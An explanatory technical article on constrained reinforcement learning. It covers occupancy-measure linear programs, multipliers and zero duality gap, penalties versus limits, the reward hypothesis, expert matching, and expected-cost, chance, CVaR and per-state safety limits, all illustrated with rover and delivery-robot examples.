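# Constrained reinforcement learning for safety limits and closeness to an expert

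## How reinforcement learning with limits is set up

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a single number, and in the standard version it has to cover everything the designer cares about. Constrained reinforcement learning imposes some of these requirements as separate limits instead. The usual limits are on unsafe behaviour, such as how often a robot may hit something, and on how far the agent may stray from the way an expert does the task.

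### A rover among rocks

A small grid world is enough to introduce the basic terms. The experiments in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) use a version in which a rover starts in the top-left corner and has to reach a goal in the bottom-right corner without hitting a rock. The *state* is the cell the rover occupies, and the *action* is the direction in which it tries to move. A random move replaces the chosen one 5% of the time. An episode ends when the rover reaches the goal or hits a rock, or after 300 steps.

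A *policy*, written π, is the rover's rule for acting. For each state it gives a probability for each action. Following a policy from the start to the end of an episode produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions along the way. Each step also yields a *reward*, here a small negative number, so that short trips score better than long ones. The *return* of a policy is the total reward to expect from it, with later rewards counting for less:

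J_R(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and for the rover it is 0.99. If each step subtracted one point, a ten-step trip would score −9.56 instead of −10, and a twenty-step trip would score −18.21 instead of −20. E stands for the average over everything random: the starting state, the slips, and the policy's choices.

The return includes no penalty for hitting rocks. In this grid, the episode ends with a reward of zero whether the rover reaches the goal or hits a rock, so the step penalty alone would favour driving into the nearest rock. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) uses an earlier version of the grid in which reaching the goal earns a reward, but the shorter path runs past more rocks. The conflict there is between speed and safety, which is more typical.

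An *expert* is a person or existing controller that already does the task well. For the rover, it might be a human operator who has steered it to the goal a few dozen times. Each recorded run is a *demonstrated trajectory*. The learner has these runs but not the expert's policy, so it can only estimate that policy from the runs.

### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard model of such a problem. It consists of states, actions, a reward, a discount factor, a distribution of starting states, and the probability of moving to each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that, once the current state and action are known, the next state does not depend on earlier ones.

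A *constrained* Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with its own limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define a cost exactly as one defines a reward, as a number that arrives at every step. Its expected discounted total is

J_C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

and the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

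If there are several costs, each has its own such inequality. A policy that satisfies all of them is *feasible*, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest return. A problem may have no feasible policy. For example, if the rover must take a road between rocks to reach the goal, random slips will cause some crashes, and no policy can meet a limit below the resulting crash rate.

For the rover, the cost is 1 on the step when it hits a rock and 0 on every other step, and Miryoosefi and colleagues set the limit d at 0.2. Since a crash ends the episode, J_C is nearly the probability of crashing, but discounting lowers it. A crash after 50 steps counts as only 0.61 of a crash, so a rover that tends to crash late could hit a rock in more than one episode in five and still meet the limit. Anyone checking a safety figure against such a limit needs to know whether the figure is discounted.

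The limit also applies to an average over episodes, not to each episode. Researchers have proposed stricter kinds of limit, but McMahan (2025) observed in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that most work still deals with limits on expected cost.

### Occupancy measures and the linear program

Changing the rover's action in one cell changes which cells it visits afterwards, so the return is a complicated function of the policy's action probabilities. A change of variables simplifies this function, which makes the best feasible policy easier to find.

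The *occupancy measure* of a policy, x(s,a), is the expected number of times the policy visits state s and takes action a there, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. Every visit to a pair brings that pair's reward and that pair's cost, so, summing over all pairs,

J_R(π) = Σ R(s,a) x(s,a)

J_C(π) = Σ C(s,a) x(s,a)

Here R(s,a) and C(s,a) are the expected reward and cost of taking action a in state s. Neither depends on the policy, so the total reward and total cost are both linear in x.

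Not every table of numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. The visits have to add up: the discounted visits to a cell must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it from other cells. These flow conditions are linear too. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, give a direct proof that they are also sufficient. Any non-negative x that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of a policy, and dividing recovers that policy:

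π(a|s) = x(s,a) / (sum of x(s,·) over all actions in s)

The constrained problem is therefore a linear program, which maximises a linear function subject to linear equalities and inequalities, and reliable solvers exist for it. Linear programming is also a well-known way to solve ordinary Markov decision processes, which have no cost limit. *Linear programming formulation* (2026), a set of course notes, shows that adding a limit adds one more constraint to the program. The standard reference for this approach is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

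A small example shows what the program does. Suppose the rover starts at a fork. One route is a gap between rocks, with a return of −10 and a crash probability of 0.4. The other is a detour, with a return of −20 and a crash probability of 0.1. Each route counts as a single action, and there is no discounting. The two unknowns, x(gap) and x(detour), must sum to 1. The program maximises −10·x(gap) − 20·x(detour) while keeping 0.4·x(gap) + 0.1·x(detour) at or below 0.2. The solution is x(gap) = 1/3 and x(detour) = 2/3, for a return of −16.67. Always taking the gap would break the limit, while always taking the detour would be safer than the limit requires and lower the return by 3.33.

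So the best policy here is random, which is never necessary in an ordinary Markov decision process. However, if the rover may start in any cell, it has to randomise in at most one. According to the notes, a corner solution of a linear program has at most as many positive entries as the program has constraints, and n cells with one cost limit give n + 1 constraints. Each cell needs at least one positive entry, which leaves at most one extra entry for a second action in some cell.

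A second difference from the ordinary case matters more in practice. An ordinary Markov decision process has a policy that is best from every starting state, but Tercan and Ozay (2025) stress in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that this fails when there is a limit. Suppose that half of all episodes now begin right beside the goal, where the rover cannot crash. Taking the gap every time it faces the fork gives an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is exactly the limit, so the best policy no longer includes the detour. The fork is as dangerous as before, but the safe episodes lower the average cost. If the rover is then deployed where every episode begins at the fork, the same policy crashes at twice the permitted rate. In general, a change in the starting distribution means solving the problem again, although Tercan and Ozay derive bounds on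 how much return the old policy could be losing, provided it still meets the limit.

It is easy to set the limit on the wrong scale, because the occupancy measure is defined in two ways. Some texts, including the course notes, multiply it by (1 − γ) so that its entries sum to 1. In the form that Syed and colleagues use, the entries sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for the rover. Both forms give the same policy if the limit is scaled to match, so a limit of 0.2 in Syed and colleagues' form becomes 0.002 in the course notes' form.

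Linear programming needs one unknown for every pair of state and action, and it needs every transition probability in advance. An 8-by-8 grid with four moves has only 256 unknowns. But a walking robot whose state is a list of joint positions and speeds has infinitely many states, and its designer seldom knows the transition probabilities. Achiam and colleagues started from these limitations, and the methods developed after linear programming mostly try to approximate its answer from experience.

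### Multipliers, mixed policies and KL divergence

A *multiplier* is a weight on cost. Training subtracts the weighted cost from the reward and adjusts the weight until a policy that maximizes the result also meets the limit. At the fork with multiplier λ, the gap is worth −10 − 0.4λ and the detour −20 − 0.1λ. The gap is better until λ reaches 33.3, where the two tie and the one-third, two-thirds split is among the best policies. Above that, the detour is better. The multiplier at the tie is also the rate at which the best return rises as the limit is loosened, so moving the limit from 0.20 to 0.21 would raise the best return by 33.3 × 0.01, or 0.33. If the best unrestricted policy already meets the limit, the multiplier is zero. A *fixed penalty* has the same form, but the designer picks the weight before training and keeps it fixed.

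A *mixed policy* is a set of ordinary policies with a probability attached to each. The agent draws one of them at the start of an episode and follows it to the end, as in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004). The expected return and expected cost of the mixture are the weighted averages of its members' returns and costs, so mixing a policy that is too risky with one that is too cautious can meet the cost limit exactly. A feasible mixture may therefore contain infeasible members. For example, a rover that draws "always the gap" one time in three has an expected cost of 0.2, but in a third of its episodes it runs a policy with a crash probability of 0.4.

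Syed and colleagues show that averaging the members' occupancy measures and dividing as before turns any mixed policy into a single ordinary one with the same expected return. The expected cost also stays the same, because it is linear in the occupancy measure. Averaging the action probabilities directly would generally give a wrong answer, because the members visit each cell with different frequencies.

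*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For two policies' action probabilities p and q in the same state it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln( p(a) / q(a) )

If the expert goes right in some cell with probability 0.9 and down with probability 0.1, while the learner does each half the time, the divergence of the learner from the expert is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. Exchanging their roles gives 0.37, so the divergence is not symmetric. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is infinite if the learner ever takes an action that the expert never takes in that cell. To compare whole policies, the divergence is averaged over the states that one of them visits. Achiam and colleagues use such an average to keep each new policy near the previous one, but the formula also works with an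 expert in place of the previous policy.

### Where the two kinds of limit came from

The safety limit comes from the constrained Markov decision process, whose early uses had little to do with safety. Routledge, the publisher of Altman's book, says the book is about a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays and losses low while keeping throughput high. Those are the concerns of someone running a communications network. The same mathematics applies whatever the cost measures, and by 2017 Achiam and colleagues were using the example of an industrial robot arm that might damage the plant or hurt people nearby while it learned to motivate the model.

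Closeness to an expert came from *apprenticeship learning*. Abbeel and Ng took highway driving as their example, where a driver trades off factors such as following distance, speed and lane position. Both of them could drive, but they did not believe they could write down the reward for driving well. They proposed to watch an expert instead and match the expert's feature expectations, the discounted totals of chosen measurements such as collisions or time in the middle lane. Closeness here stood in for a reward that nobody could state, rather than limiting the pursuit of some other reward. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, also treated the reward as unknown. In a later paper with Bowling, they wrote that the apprentice's policy may look very different from the expert's as long as it performs at least as well.

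Miryoosefi and colleagues combine the two traditions in one formulation. They replace the single reward with a list of measurements taken at every step, and look for a mixed policy whose expected discounted totals fall inside a target set. The set must be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. "Crash total at most 0.2" describes a convex set, and so does "totals within a given distance of the expert's". Requiring both gives the overlap of the two sets, which is also convex. The reward can be one of the measurements, with a minimum that the designer raises until no policy can reach it. Their algorithm accepts any convex set, whereas the earlier methods they compare it with handle only a separate bound on each quantity. In their experiments, the rover had a crash limit, a minimum reward and a requirement to spread its visits over the grid, but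 no expert to stay close to.

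## Choosing between a reward penalty and a separate limit

A designer who wants fewer crashes can subtract a fixed penalty for each crash from the reward, or leave the reward unchanged and cap the expected number of crashes. Both use the same cost signal, but they can produce different policies even when only two actions are available.

### One problem, solved with a penalty and with a limit

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, with a return of 10 and an expected cost of 0.5, or a slow route, with a return of 6 and no cost. The limit on expected cost is 0.2.

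Under a fixed penalty with weight w, the fast route scores 10 − 0.5w and the slow route scores 6, so the scores are equal when w is 8. The best policy always takes the fast route when w is below 8, at two and a half times the permitted cost of 0.2, and always takes the slow route when w is above 8, which leaves the permitted cost unused.

The best feasible policy takes the fast route in 40% of episodes. Its expected cost is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and its return is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6. When w is exactly 8, a policy that takes the fast route with probability p scores 6 + 4p − 8 × 0.5p, which is 6 for every p. The 40% policy therefore ties with every other policy at that weight, and maximising the penalised reward may produce any of them.

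The weight of 8 at which the two routes tie also doesn't depend on the limit. With a limit of 0.1 the robot should take the fast route 20% of the time, and with a limit of 0.4 it should do so 80% of the time, but the tie stays at 8 in both cases. A change in the returns does move it. If a new road raises the fast route's return to 11, the tie moves to 10, and a robot trained with a weight of 9 would switch from never taking the fast route to always taking it. The limit of 0.2 would not need to change, and the best feasible policy would still take the fast route 40% of the time.

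An example with only two routes makes penalties look worse than they often are. If we add a third route with a return of 8.5 and a cost of 0.2, any penalty weight between 5 and 12.5 selects it, and it is also the correct choice under the limit. A robot that makes hundreds of small choices between speed and safety has many such intermediate policies, so a well-chosen weight may produce a policy whose cost is close to the limit.

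### Zero duality gap

In the two-route example, some weight matched the constrained optimum in value. This holds far more generally. For any weight λ of zero or more, consider the highest value that any policy can reach on

J_R(π) − λ( J_C(π) − d )

A feasible policy has J_C(π) ≤ d, so the subtraction does not lower its value. The highest value is therefore at least the best feasible return, so every λ gives an upper bound on that return. For the robot, λ = 4 gives a bound of 8.8, λ = 12 gives 8.4, and λ = 8 gives 7.6, which equals the best feasible return. The *duality gap*, the distance between the lowest of these bounds and the best feasible return, is zero here.

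Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero whenever rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly within every limit (Slater's condition). They considered how the best return changes as the limit moves. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits gives a policy whose return and cost are the averages of theirs. The best return at the limit halfway between them is therefore at least the average of the two best returns, so the graph of best return against limit never falls below the line segment joining any two of its points. At each point on such a graph, some straight line touches the graph and never falls below it, and the slope of that line is the matching penalty weight.

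Penalties and limits therefore cover the same range of trade-offs. But the weight that matches a given limit depends on the transition probabilities, which the designer seldom knows. Paternain and colleagues add that a weight has no straightforward relation to the cost of the policy it produces, and that tuning the weights by hand can be as hard as solving the learning problem. Their theorem mainly helps algorithms that search for the weight during training. The search covers only one weight per limit, and because the upper bound is a convex function of the weights, it cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not the global one, as long as the algorithm can solve the penalised problem at each step.

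The theorem covers all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. If the network can approximate any policy to within an error ε, the gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε at a discount factor of 0.99. Paternain and colleagues warn that common networks may not approximate every policy well, since they output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. For example, a single bell curve over steering angles cannot represent a policy that takes the left bridge 40% of the time and the right bridge otherwise.

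The duality gap can also be positive when the designer is unsure of the transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example where the limit must hold under the worst transition probability within a range. The gap is positive in that example and returns to zero when the range shrinks to a single value. The 2019 proof averages occupancy measures to get the policy it needs. This works only for one known set of transition probabilities, so the proof does not carry over to a range of them.

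### When the right weight does not give the right policy

Even with the gap at zero, a designer who knows the weight of 8 knows that a return of 7.6 is possible, but not how the robot can reach it. One approach is to find the best multiplier, add the cost to the reward with that fixed weight, and solve the result as an ordinary Markov decision process. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, explains why this can fail. An ordinary process never needs a random policy, so the solver may return one without randomness, which is wrong if the constrained problem requires it. The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves at random, every strategy does equally well on average, but only the random strategy leaves the opponent nothing to exploit.

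In the two-route example, the designer could mix the two answers by hand. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitoring task where the penalised answers look less like the solution. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible in a base between them. It can stay in a region or return to base, but from the base it must move to one of the regions. Choosing between the available moves with equal probability solves the task. If the agent instead earns a reward of 1 per step at the base and a fixed weight per step in each region, no choice of weights singles out this solution. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to base as often as it can, which is half the time, but the reward doesn't make it divide the other half evenly between the regions.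 If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region permanently. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same reward.

Randomness may be unacceptable in some applications. The blog post's examples are self-driving cars and a website where a die decides what each customer sees. Carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers make such behaviour reproducible, but it remains hard to explain or to answer for. If the designer rules out randomness, a limit and a penalty can also lead to different returns. Suppose the robot has a third route with a return of 7 and a cost of 0.2. This is the best feasible choice without randomisation, but no penalty weight makes it the highest-scoring route. Below a weight of 8 the fast route scores higher, above 8 the slow route does, and at 8 they both score 6, while the third scores 5.4. A designer who wants the third route therefore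 has to impose the limit directly. This can be difficult, because even checking whether any non-random policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, like the travelling-salesman problem.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper on constraints in deep learning generally, bases its first argument against fixed penalties on the same kind of failure. Its example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some ε between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where sin x equals ε. Minimising cos x + c sin x instead gives x = π/2 for every c below 1, which breaks the limit, and x = 0 for every c above 1, which satisfies it with far more room than necessary. The argument is stronger for an ordinary neural network than for reinforcement learning with random policies, where mixing policies can achieve the missing trade-offs.

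### Arguments for a separate limit

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state safety requirements. They start from engineering practice, where making a system safe means keeping it away from the circumstances that lead to harm. A reward penalty turns this requirement into a trade-off, and they object that nobody can check before training whether a given penalty weight corresponds to the requirement. If the weight is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may not learn anything. The objection holds despite the theory of the duality gap, which guarantees that a matching weight exists but gives the designer no way to recognise it in advance.

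Finding a suitable penalty weight by trial and error takes a lot of computation when each trial is a full training run. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, where a network had to work without half of its parameters, searching by repeated halving took seven runs, while a constrained method can need only one. They also point out that raising a limit from 0.2 to 0.3 is a visible change to the requirement, which others can contest, whereas lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning. With only a penalty, someone can still measure how often the system does harm, but has no stated limit to compare the measurement with.

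Ray and colleagues also argue that a fixed penalty gives no protection during training, because at best the policy is safe once learning has finished. This matters for a robot that learns in the real world. Formulating the problem as a constrained Markov decision process does not provide this protection either. As they acknowledge, the formulation defines which policies are acceptable but not how an agent can stay within the limits while it explores. An adjustable multiplier usually starts at zero and rises only after the policy has broken the limit. Any protection during training therefore has to come from the choice of algorithm.

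They also hold that below some level, reducing the cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. A limit expresses this directly, while a penalty keeps trading return for safety at the same rate all the way down to zero cost. The claim is plausible for motor temperature or joint wear, but much less plausible for injuries, where one fewer is always better. Under a limit of 0.2 injuries per episode, a policy that causes none gets no credit over one that causes 0.2. In such cases, a designer can combine the two, using a limit to set the worst acceptable rate and a penalty to reward improvement below it.

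Finally, Ray and colleagues conjecture, without an experiment, that cost functions can be reused across tasks. A reward for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another, but a cost function for striking a person applies whatever the robot is building. This supports keeping the cost function separate more than it supports using a limit, because a designer could subtract the same cost from the next task's reward. The penalty weight would not carry over, as the new road example showed. The limit would keep its meaning in the new task, although there may be no policy that can meet it.

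### Whether a limit only moves the problem

A common criticism of constrained reinforcement learning is that it moves the problem of specifying what people want from the reward to the cost without solving it. A reward that captures what people want is hard to write, and an agent that maximises a slightly wrong one can behave badly. A cost function can be wrong in the same ways.

Ray and colleagues reply that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn cost functions. They add that dividing the specification into things to do and things not to do should make the safety part easier to learn. The first claim is reasonable, but it applies equally to a cost that enters the reward as a penalty. The second is again a conjecture. Neither claim resolves the criticism when the cost function omits a hazard. If a rover's cost counts only collisions with rocks, no limit on that cost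 will keep it away from a cliff.

A limit can even make some errors in the cost function more harmful, because the best feasible policy usually has a measured cost right at the limit. Suppose the delivery robot's sensors miss half of all crashes. The policy that takes the fast route 40% of the time then has a measured cost of 0.2 but a true cost of 0.4. A penalty weight of 9 would have kept the robot on the slow route, with no crashes, but only by luck, since a weight of 7 would have done far worse than the limit. Still, a designer who doubts the sensors should set the limit well below the level that is actually tolerable.

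The criticism is therefore right about the cost function, but with a limit, the designer doesn't have to guess how much delivery time a crash is worth. The designer instead states how many crashes are allowed, which a regulator or customer can understand and anyone with the records can check.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is often the better model for something the designer merely wants to discourage, such as jerky movement, or for a rough proxy with no meaningful threshold. They recommend deciding whether the quantity is a preference or a requirement before choosing a method. They also concede that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and that a policy that meets a limit in training may violate it on new data, though a penalty offers no better guarantee against that.

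### What a single fixed reward can express

The theoretical defence of using reward alone is the *reward hypothesis*, which the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton put forward. It holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries, where each lottery gives a probability to every possible history of observations and actions. One reward per step is enough if and only if the preferences obey five axioms:

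- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, one is preferred or the two are equally good.
- **Transitivity.** Preferences never run in a circle.
- **Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them.
- **Continuity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same step to the front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a discount that depends only on that step.

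The first four axioms are the standard ones for rational choice under uncertainty, so a defender of reward-only design can say that any goal that reward cannot express is suspect. A limit on expected cost is such a goal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) says that such a limit conflicts with the axioms because feasibility depends on an average, so mixing in a safe option can make an infeasible strategy feasible.

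For example, the fast route alone breaks the limit, so the designer prefers the slow one. Suppose each route is then mixed with the slow route, with a weight of 40% on the original option. The fast route becomes the 40% policy, which is feasible and has a return of 7.6, while the slow route still has a return of 6. The designer now prefers the mix containing the fast route, which violates independence. Continuity fails as well. The 40% policy is better than the slow route, which is better than the infeasible fast route. But blending any amount of the fast route into the 40% policy breaks the limit and makes it worse than the slow route, so no blend of the two is exactly as good as the slow route.

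Whether this counts against limits depends on where the limit comes from. Someone who bears the consequences of every crash, and minds each one equally, should be able to say how much return would make up for a crash, and a fixed penalty is then the correct model. A limit on the average fits better when a regulator holds an operator to an average over its whole fleet, because that average is the requirement. Some people also refuse to trade any injury for a faster delivery. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function cannot represent values that cannot be compared or put on a common scale.

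Matching an expert raises a different difficulty, because fixed rewards can't always single out the expert's behavior. Suppose a human driver takes the fast route on 30% of trips and the robot should do the same. If each route has a fixed reward, the expected total is linear in p, the robot's share of fast trips. The total is highest at p = 0 or p = 1, or equal for every p, so no choice of rewards makes 0.3 the only best share. A measure of distance from the expert, such as (p − 0.3)², is lowest only at p = 0.3.

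A reward that changes during training solves this. At each stage, the reward for the fast route is 2(0.3 − p), where p is the robot's average share of trips on that route so far, and the reward for the slow route is zero. While the average is below 0.3, the fast route earns a positive reward and the robot learns to take it. Once the average passes 0.3, the reward turns negative and the robot switches to the slow route. With enough stages, the average over all the learned policies settles at 0.3. Each stage is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a different reward. The same method works for any goal that is a convex function of how often the policy visits each state and action, including closeness to an expert who behaves differently from trip to trip. If the expert always took the same route, a fixed reward for that route would be enough.

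In *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) found a further difference between expert matching and cost limits. A policy's expected average cost is the same over one episode, ten or a million, even though the actual cost over any particular ten may be higher. Its expected distance from an expert, however, depends on the number of episodes. A robot that chooses the fast route at random with probability 0.3 matches the driver perfectly in the long run, but over ten trips it may take that route five times or not at all. In one of their tests, an expert spent a third of the time in one state and two thirds in another. An agent that remembered its history matched these proportions in every 12-step episode, while the policy that was best on average missed them in some episodes.

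They also show that a fixed reward can express this goal for single episodes if the reward depends on the whole history and not just the current state. The learner then has to treat every possible history as a separate state. In a grid of 64 cells, episodes of 20 steps allow up to 64²⁰ sequences of cells, or about 10³⁶.

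## Writing a limit on unsafe behaviour

To write a safety limit, a designer chooses what the cost measures at each step, the period over which to add it up, and the highest total allowed. The total varies from episode to episode, so the designer must also decide whether the limit applies to the average across episodes, to all but a few episodes, or to every episode.

### What the cost records

The simplest cost, like the rover's, is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for any other. In one test by Achiam and colleagues, a simulated four-legged robot received reward for running round a circle of radius 10, and a cost of 1 for every step it spent more than 3 units to the left or right of the centre. In another, it collected apples and received a cost of 1 for each bomb it picked up.

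A yes-or-no cost is easy to define and to check afterwards, but it assigns the same value to a light touch and a full-speed collision. A graded cost, such as contact force, is higher for the collision. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) constrains a robot's speed directly instead of using the benchmark's signal of 1 for speeding. It keeps a 0-or-1 quantity for navigation because there is no comparable amount to measure.

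Adding up a graded cost also determines how many small harms count as much as one large harm. If the cost is force, ten contacts at 10 newtons count as much as one at 100 newtons, although only the hard contact may break a bone. If the cost is force squared, the hard contact counts ten times as much as the ten light ones combined. A designer who cannot write down a cost may be able to infer one from an expert's demonstrations.

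### The period and the discount

The easiest total to understand is a plain count of unsafe steps in an episode. Many algorithms limit a discounted total instead, because they can estimate it the same way they estimate the return. At the rover's discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 200 counts for 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, so seven violations around that point count for less than one violation at the start.

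A designer who starts from a tolerable rate of violations therefore has to convert it. If the agent may be unsafe on a share ρ of N steps, the limit according to *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) is

d = ρ(1 − γᴺ) / (1 − γ)

which is close to ρ/(1 − γ) when episodes are long. A rate of 0.1 with a discount factor of 0.99 becomes a limit of 10. The formula also helps in reading published limits. Achiam and colleagues gave a simulated humanoid a limit of 10, with a discount factor of 0.995 and episodes of 1,000 steps. That corresponds to about 5% of steps, or 50 per episode.

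The conversion assumes that violations occur evenly throughout the episode. Suppose a policy is safe for the first 230 steps and unsafe for the remaining 770. At a discount factor of 0.99, its discounted total is 9.9, so it meets the limit of 10 with 770 violations, although the designer meant to allow only 100. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) avoids this by limiting the undiscounted total and discounting only in the learned estimate of future cost that guides training.

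### What each kind of limit lets through

Let Z be the total cost of one episode. Suppose each episode lasts 1,000 steps and each unsafe step adds 1 to Z, with no discounting. The table shows how five kinds of limit apply to four policies. The first policy has 25 unsafe steps in every episode, while the others have all their unsafe steps in a few bad episodes.

| Limit | Requirement | 25 in every episode | 250 in 1 of 10 | 1,000 in 1 of 50 | 250 in 1 of 100 |
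|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | E[Z] ≤ 25 | met (25) | met (25) | met (20) | met (2.5) |
| Probability of exceeding a threshold | P(Z > 25) ≤ 0.05 | met (0) | broken (0.10) | met (0.02) | met (0.01) |
| Average over the worst tenth of episodes | CVaR(Z) ≤ 25 | met (25) | broken (250) | broken (200) | met (25) |
| Total in every episode | P(Z ≤ 25) = 1 | met | broken | broken | broken |
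| Every state | no unsafe step | broken | broken | broken | broken |

**Expected total.** All four policies meet this limit, which allows one episode in ten to have a cost of 250 if the rest have zero cost. *SteinGate* (2026) notes that many safe runs can offset a policy's rare, catastrophic failures.

A high-probability guarantee on the expected total still allows a single episode to exceed the limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees, with high probability, that every policy it runs during training keeps its expected total within the limit. That probability refers to randomness in the learning process, not to the share of episodes that stay within the limit. Testing can also miss the problem. Someone who runs 100 episodes of the policy in the last column has a 37% chance of seeing no bad episode.

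Dividing the expected total by the number of steps gives a limit on the average per step, E[Z]/N ≤ 0.025. For episodes of fixed length, this is equivalent to the limit on the expected total. If the length varies, the permitted number of violations grows with it, so a robot on a route twice as long is allowed twice as many collisions.

A stricter version limits the expected cost at each step, E[c_t] ≤ 0.025 for every t. A policy can then no longer concentrate its violations at the end of an episode, but it can still concentrate them in a few episodes. For example, a policy that is unsafe throughout one episode in forty meets the limit, because its expected cost is 0.025 at every step.

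**Probability of exceeding a threshold.** Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, write this form, known as a chance constraint, as

P( c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ≤ d ) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the share of episodes that may go over. The limit takes no account of how far over they go. In the table, a policy that is unsafe from start to finish in one episode in fifty meets it.

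When entering a single unsafe state counts as a failure, the designer can limit the probability of ever entering one. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a spacecraft crashing on landing, a legged robot falling over and an investor going bankrupt.

Chance constraints are harder to compute with because they depend on the whole trajectory. The occupancy measure gives the expected number of unsafe steps, but not whether they fall in one episode or in many, so the linear program no longer applies. Lu and Yi can still calculate step by step because they add the remaining cost allowance to the state. For each state and allowance, they compute the probability of later exceeding that allowance.

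They also prove that this method needs close to the smallest possible number of samples when each action has only a few possible outcomes. The remaining difficulty is computational, because their result assumes a solver for the planning problem and they do not claim that an efficient one exists.

**Conditional value at risk.** CVaR is the average cost over a chosen share of the worst episodes. For the worst tenth,

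CVaR(Z) = min over t of ( t + E[max(Z − t, 0)] / 0.1 )

The best t is the cost that separates the worst tenth of episodes from the rest, and the other term adds the average amount by which those worst episodes exceed t. CVaR depends on both how often bad episodes occur and how bad they are, so this limit excludes the policy with the 1,000-step failures. It still allows a policy with a cost of 250 in one episode in a hundred and zero in the others, because the average cost over the worst tenth is then only 25.

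CVaR adds little for a crash that ends the episode, because Z is then 0 or 1, so limiting CVaR to 0.5 over the worst tenth of episodes is the same as limiting the crash probability to 0.05. Kushwaha and colleagues use α for the share of worst cases included in the CVaR, while the robot navigation paper uses it for the share left out, so the worst tenth is α = 0.1 in the first and α = 0.9 in the second.

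*Saute RL* (2022) limits the total cost in every episode by tracking how much of the safety budget remains and including that amount in the state. The policy can then act more cautiously as the budget runs out. Costs are never negative, so once the total exceeds the budget, it stays above it.

If the total is discounted, the remaining budget also has to be rescaled at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, an unspent budget of 25 grows to 187 by step 200. Another drawback, according to *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), is that all violations count as equally bad. A policy with a total cost of 250 may therefore learn little about how to reduce it to 50.

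The strictest form limits the cost in **every state**. It requires c_t ≤ ξ at every step with probability 1, where c_t is the cost at step t and ξ is the highest cost permitted for a single step. It suits quantities that can do irreversible damage immediately, such as the torque on a robot's joint, a dose of radiation or the pressure in a reactor. The limit can change over time, as the speed limit does for a car moving along a road.

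To meet such a limit, an agent must avoid unsafe states and any states that inevitably lead to them. A car heading for a wall, for example, may already be going too fast to avoid a crash. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever, whatever disturbances occur. No policy can guarantee safety if the agent starts outside this set.

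### Which limits imply which

Capping the total in every episode also caps the expected total and CVaR at the same value. If CVaR over the worst tenth of episodes is at most 25, then the expected total is at most 25 and at most a tenth of episodes have totals above 25. The reverse implications do not hold, as the table shows.

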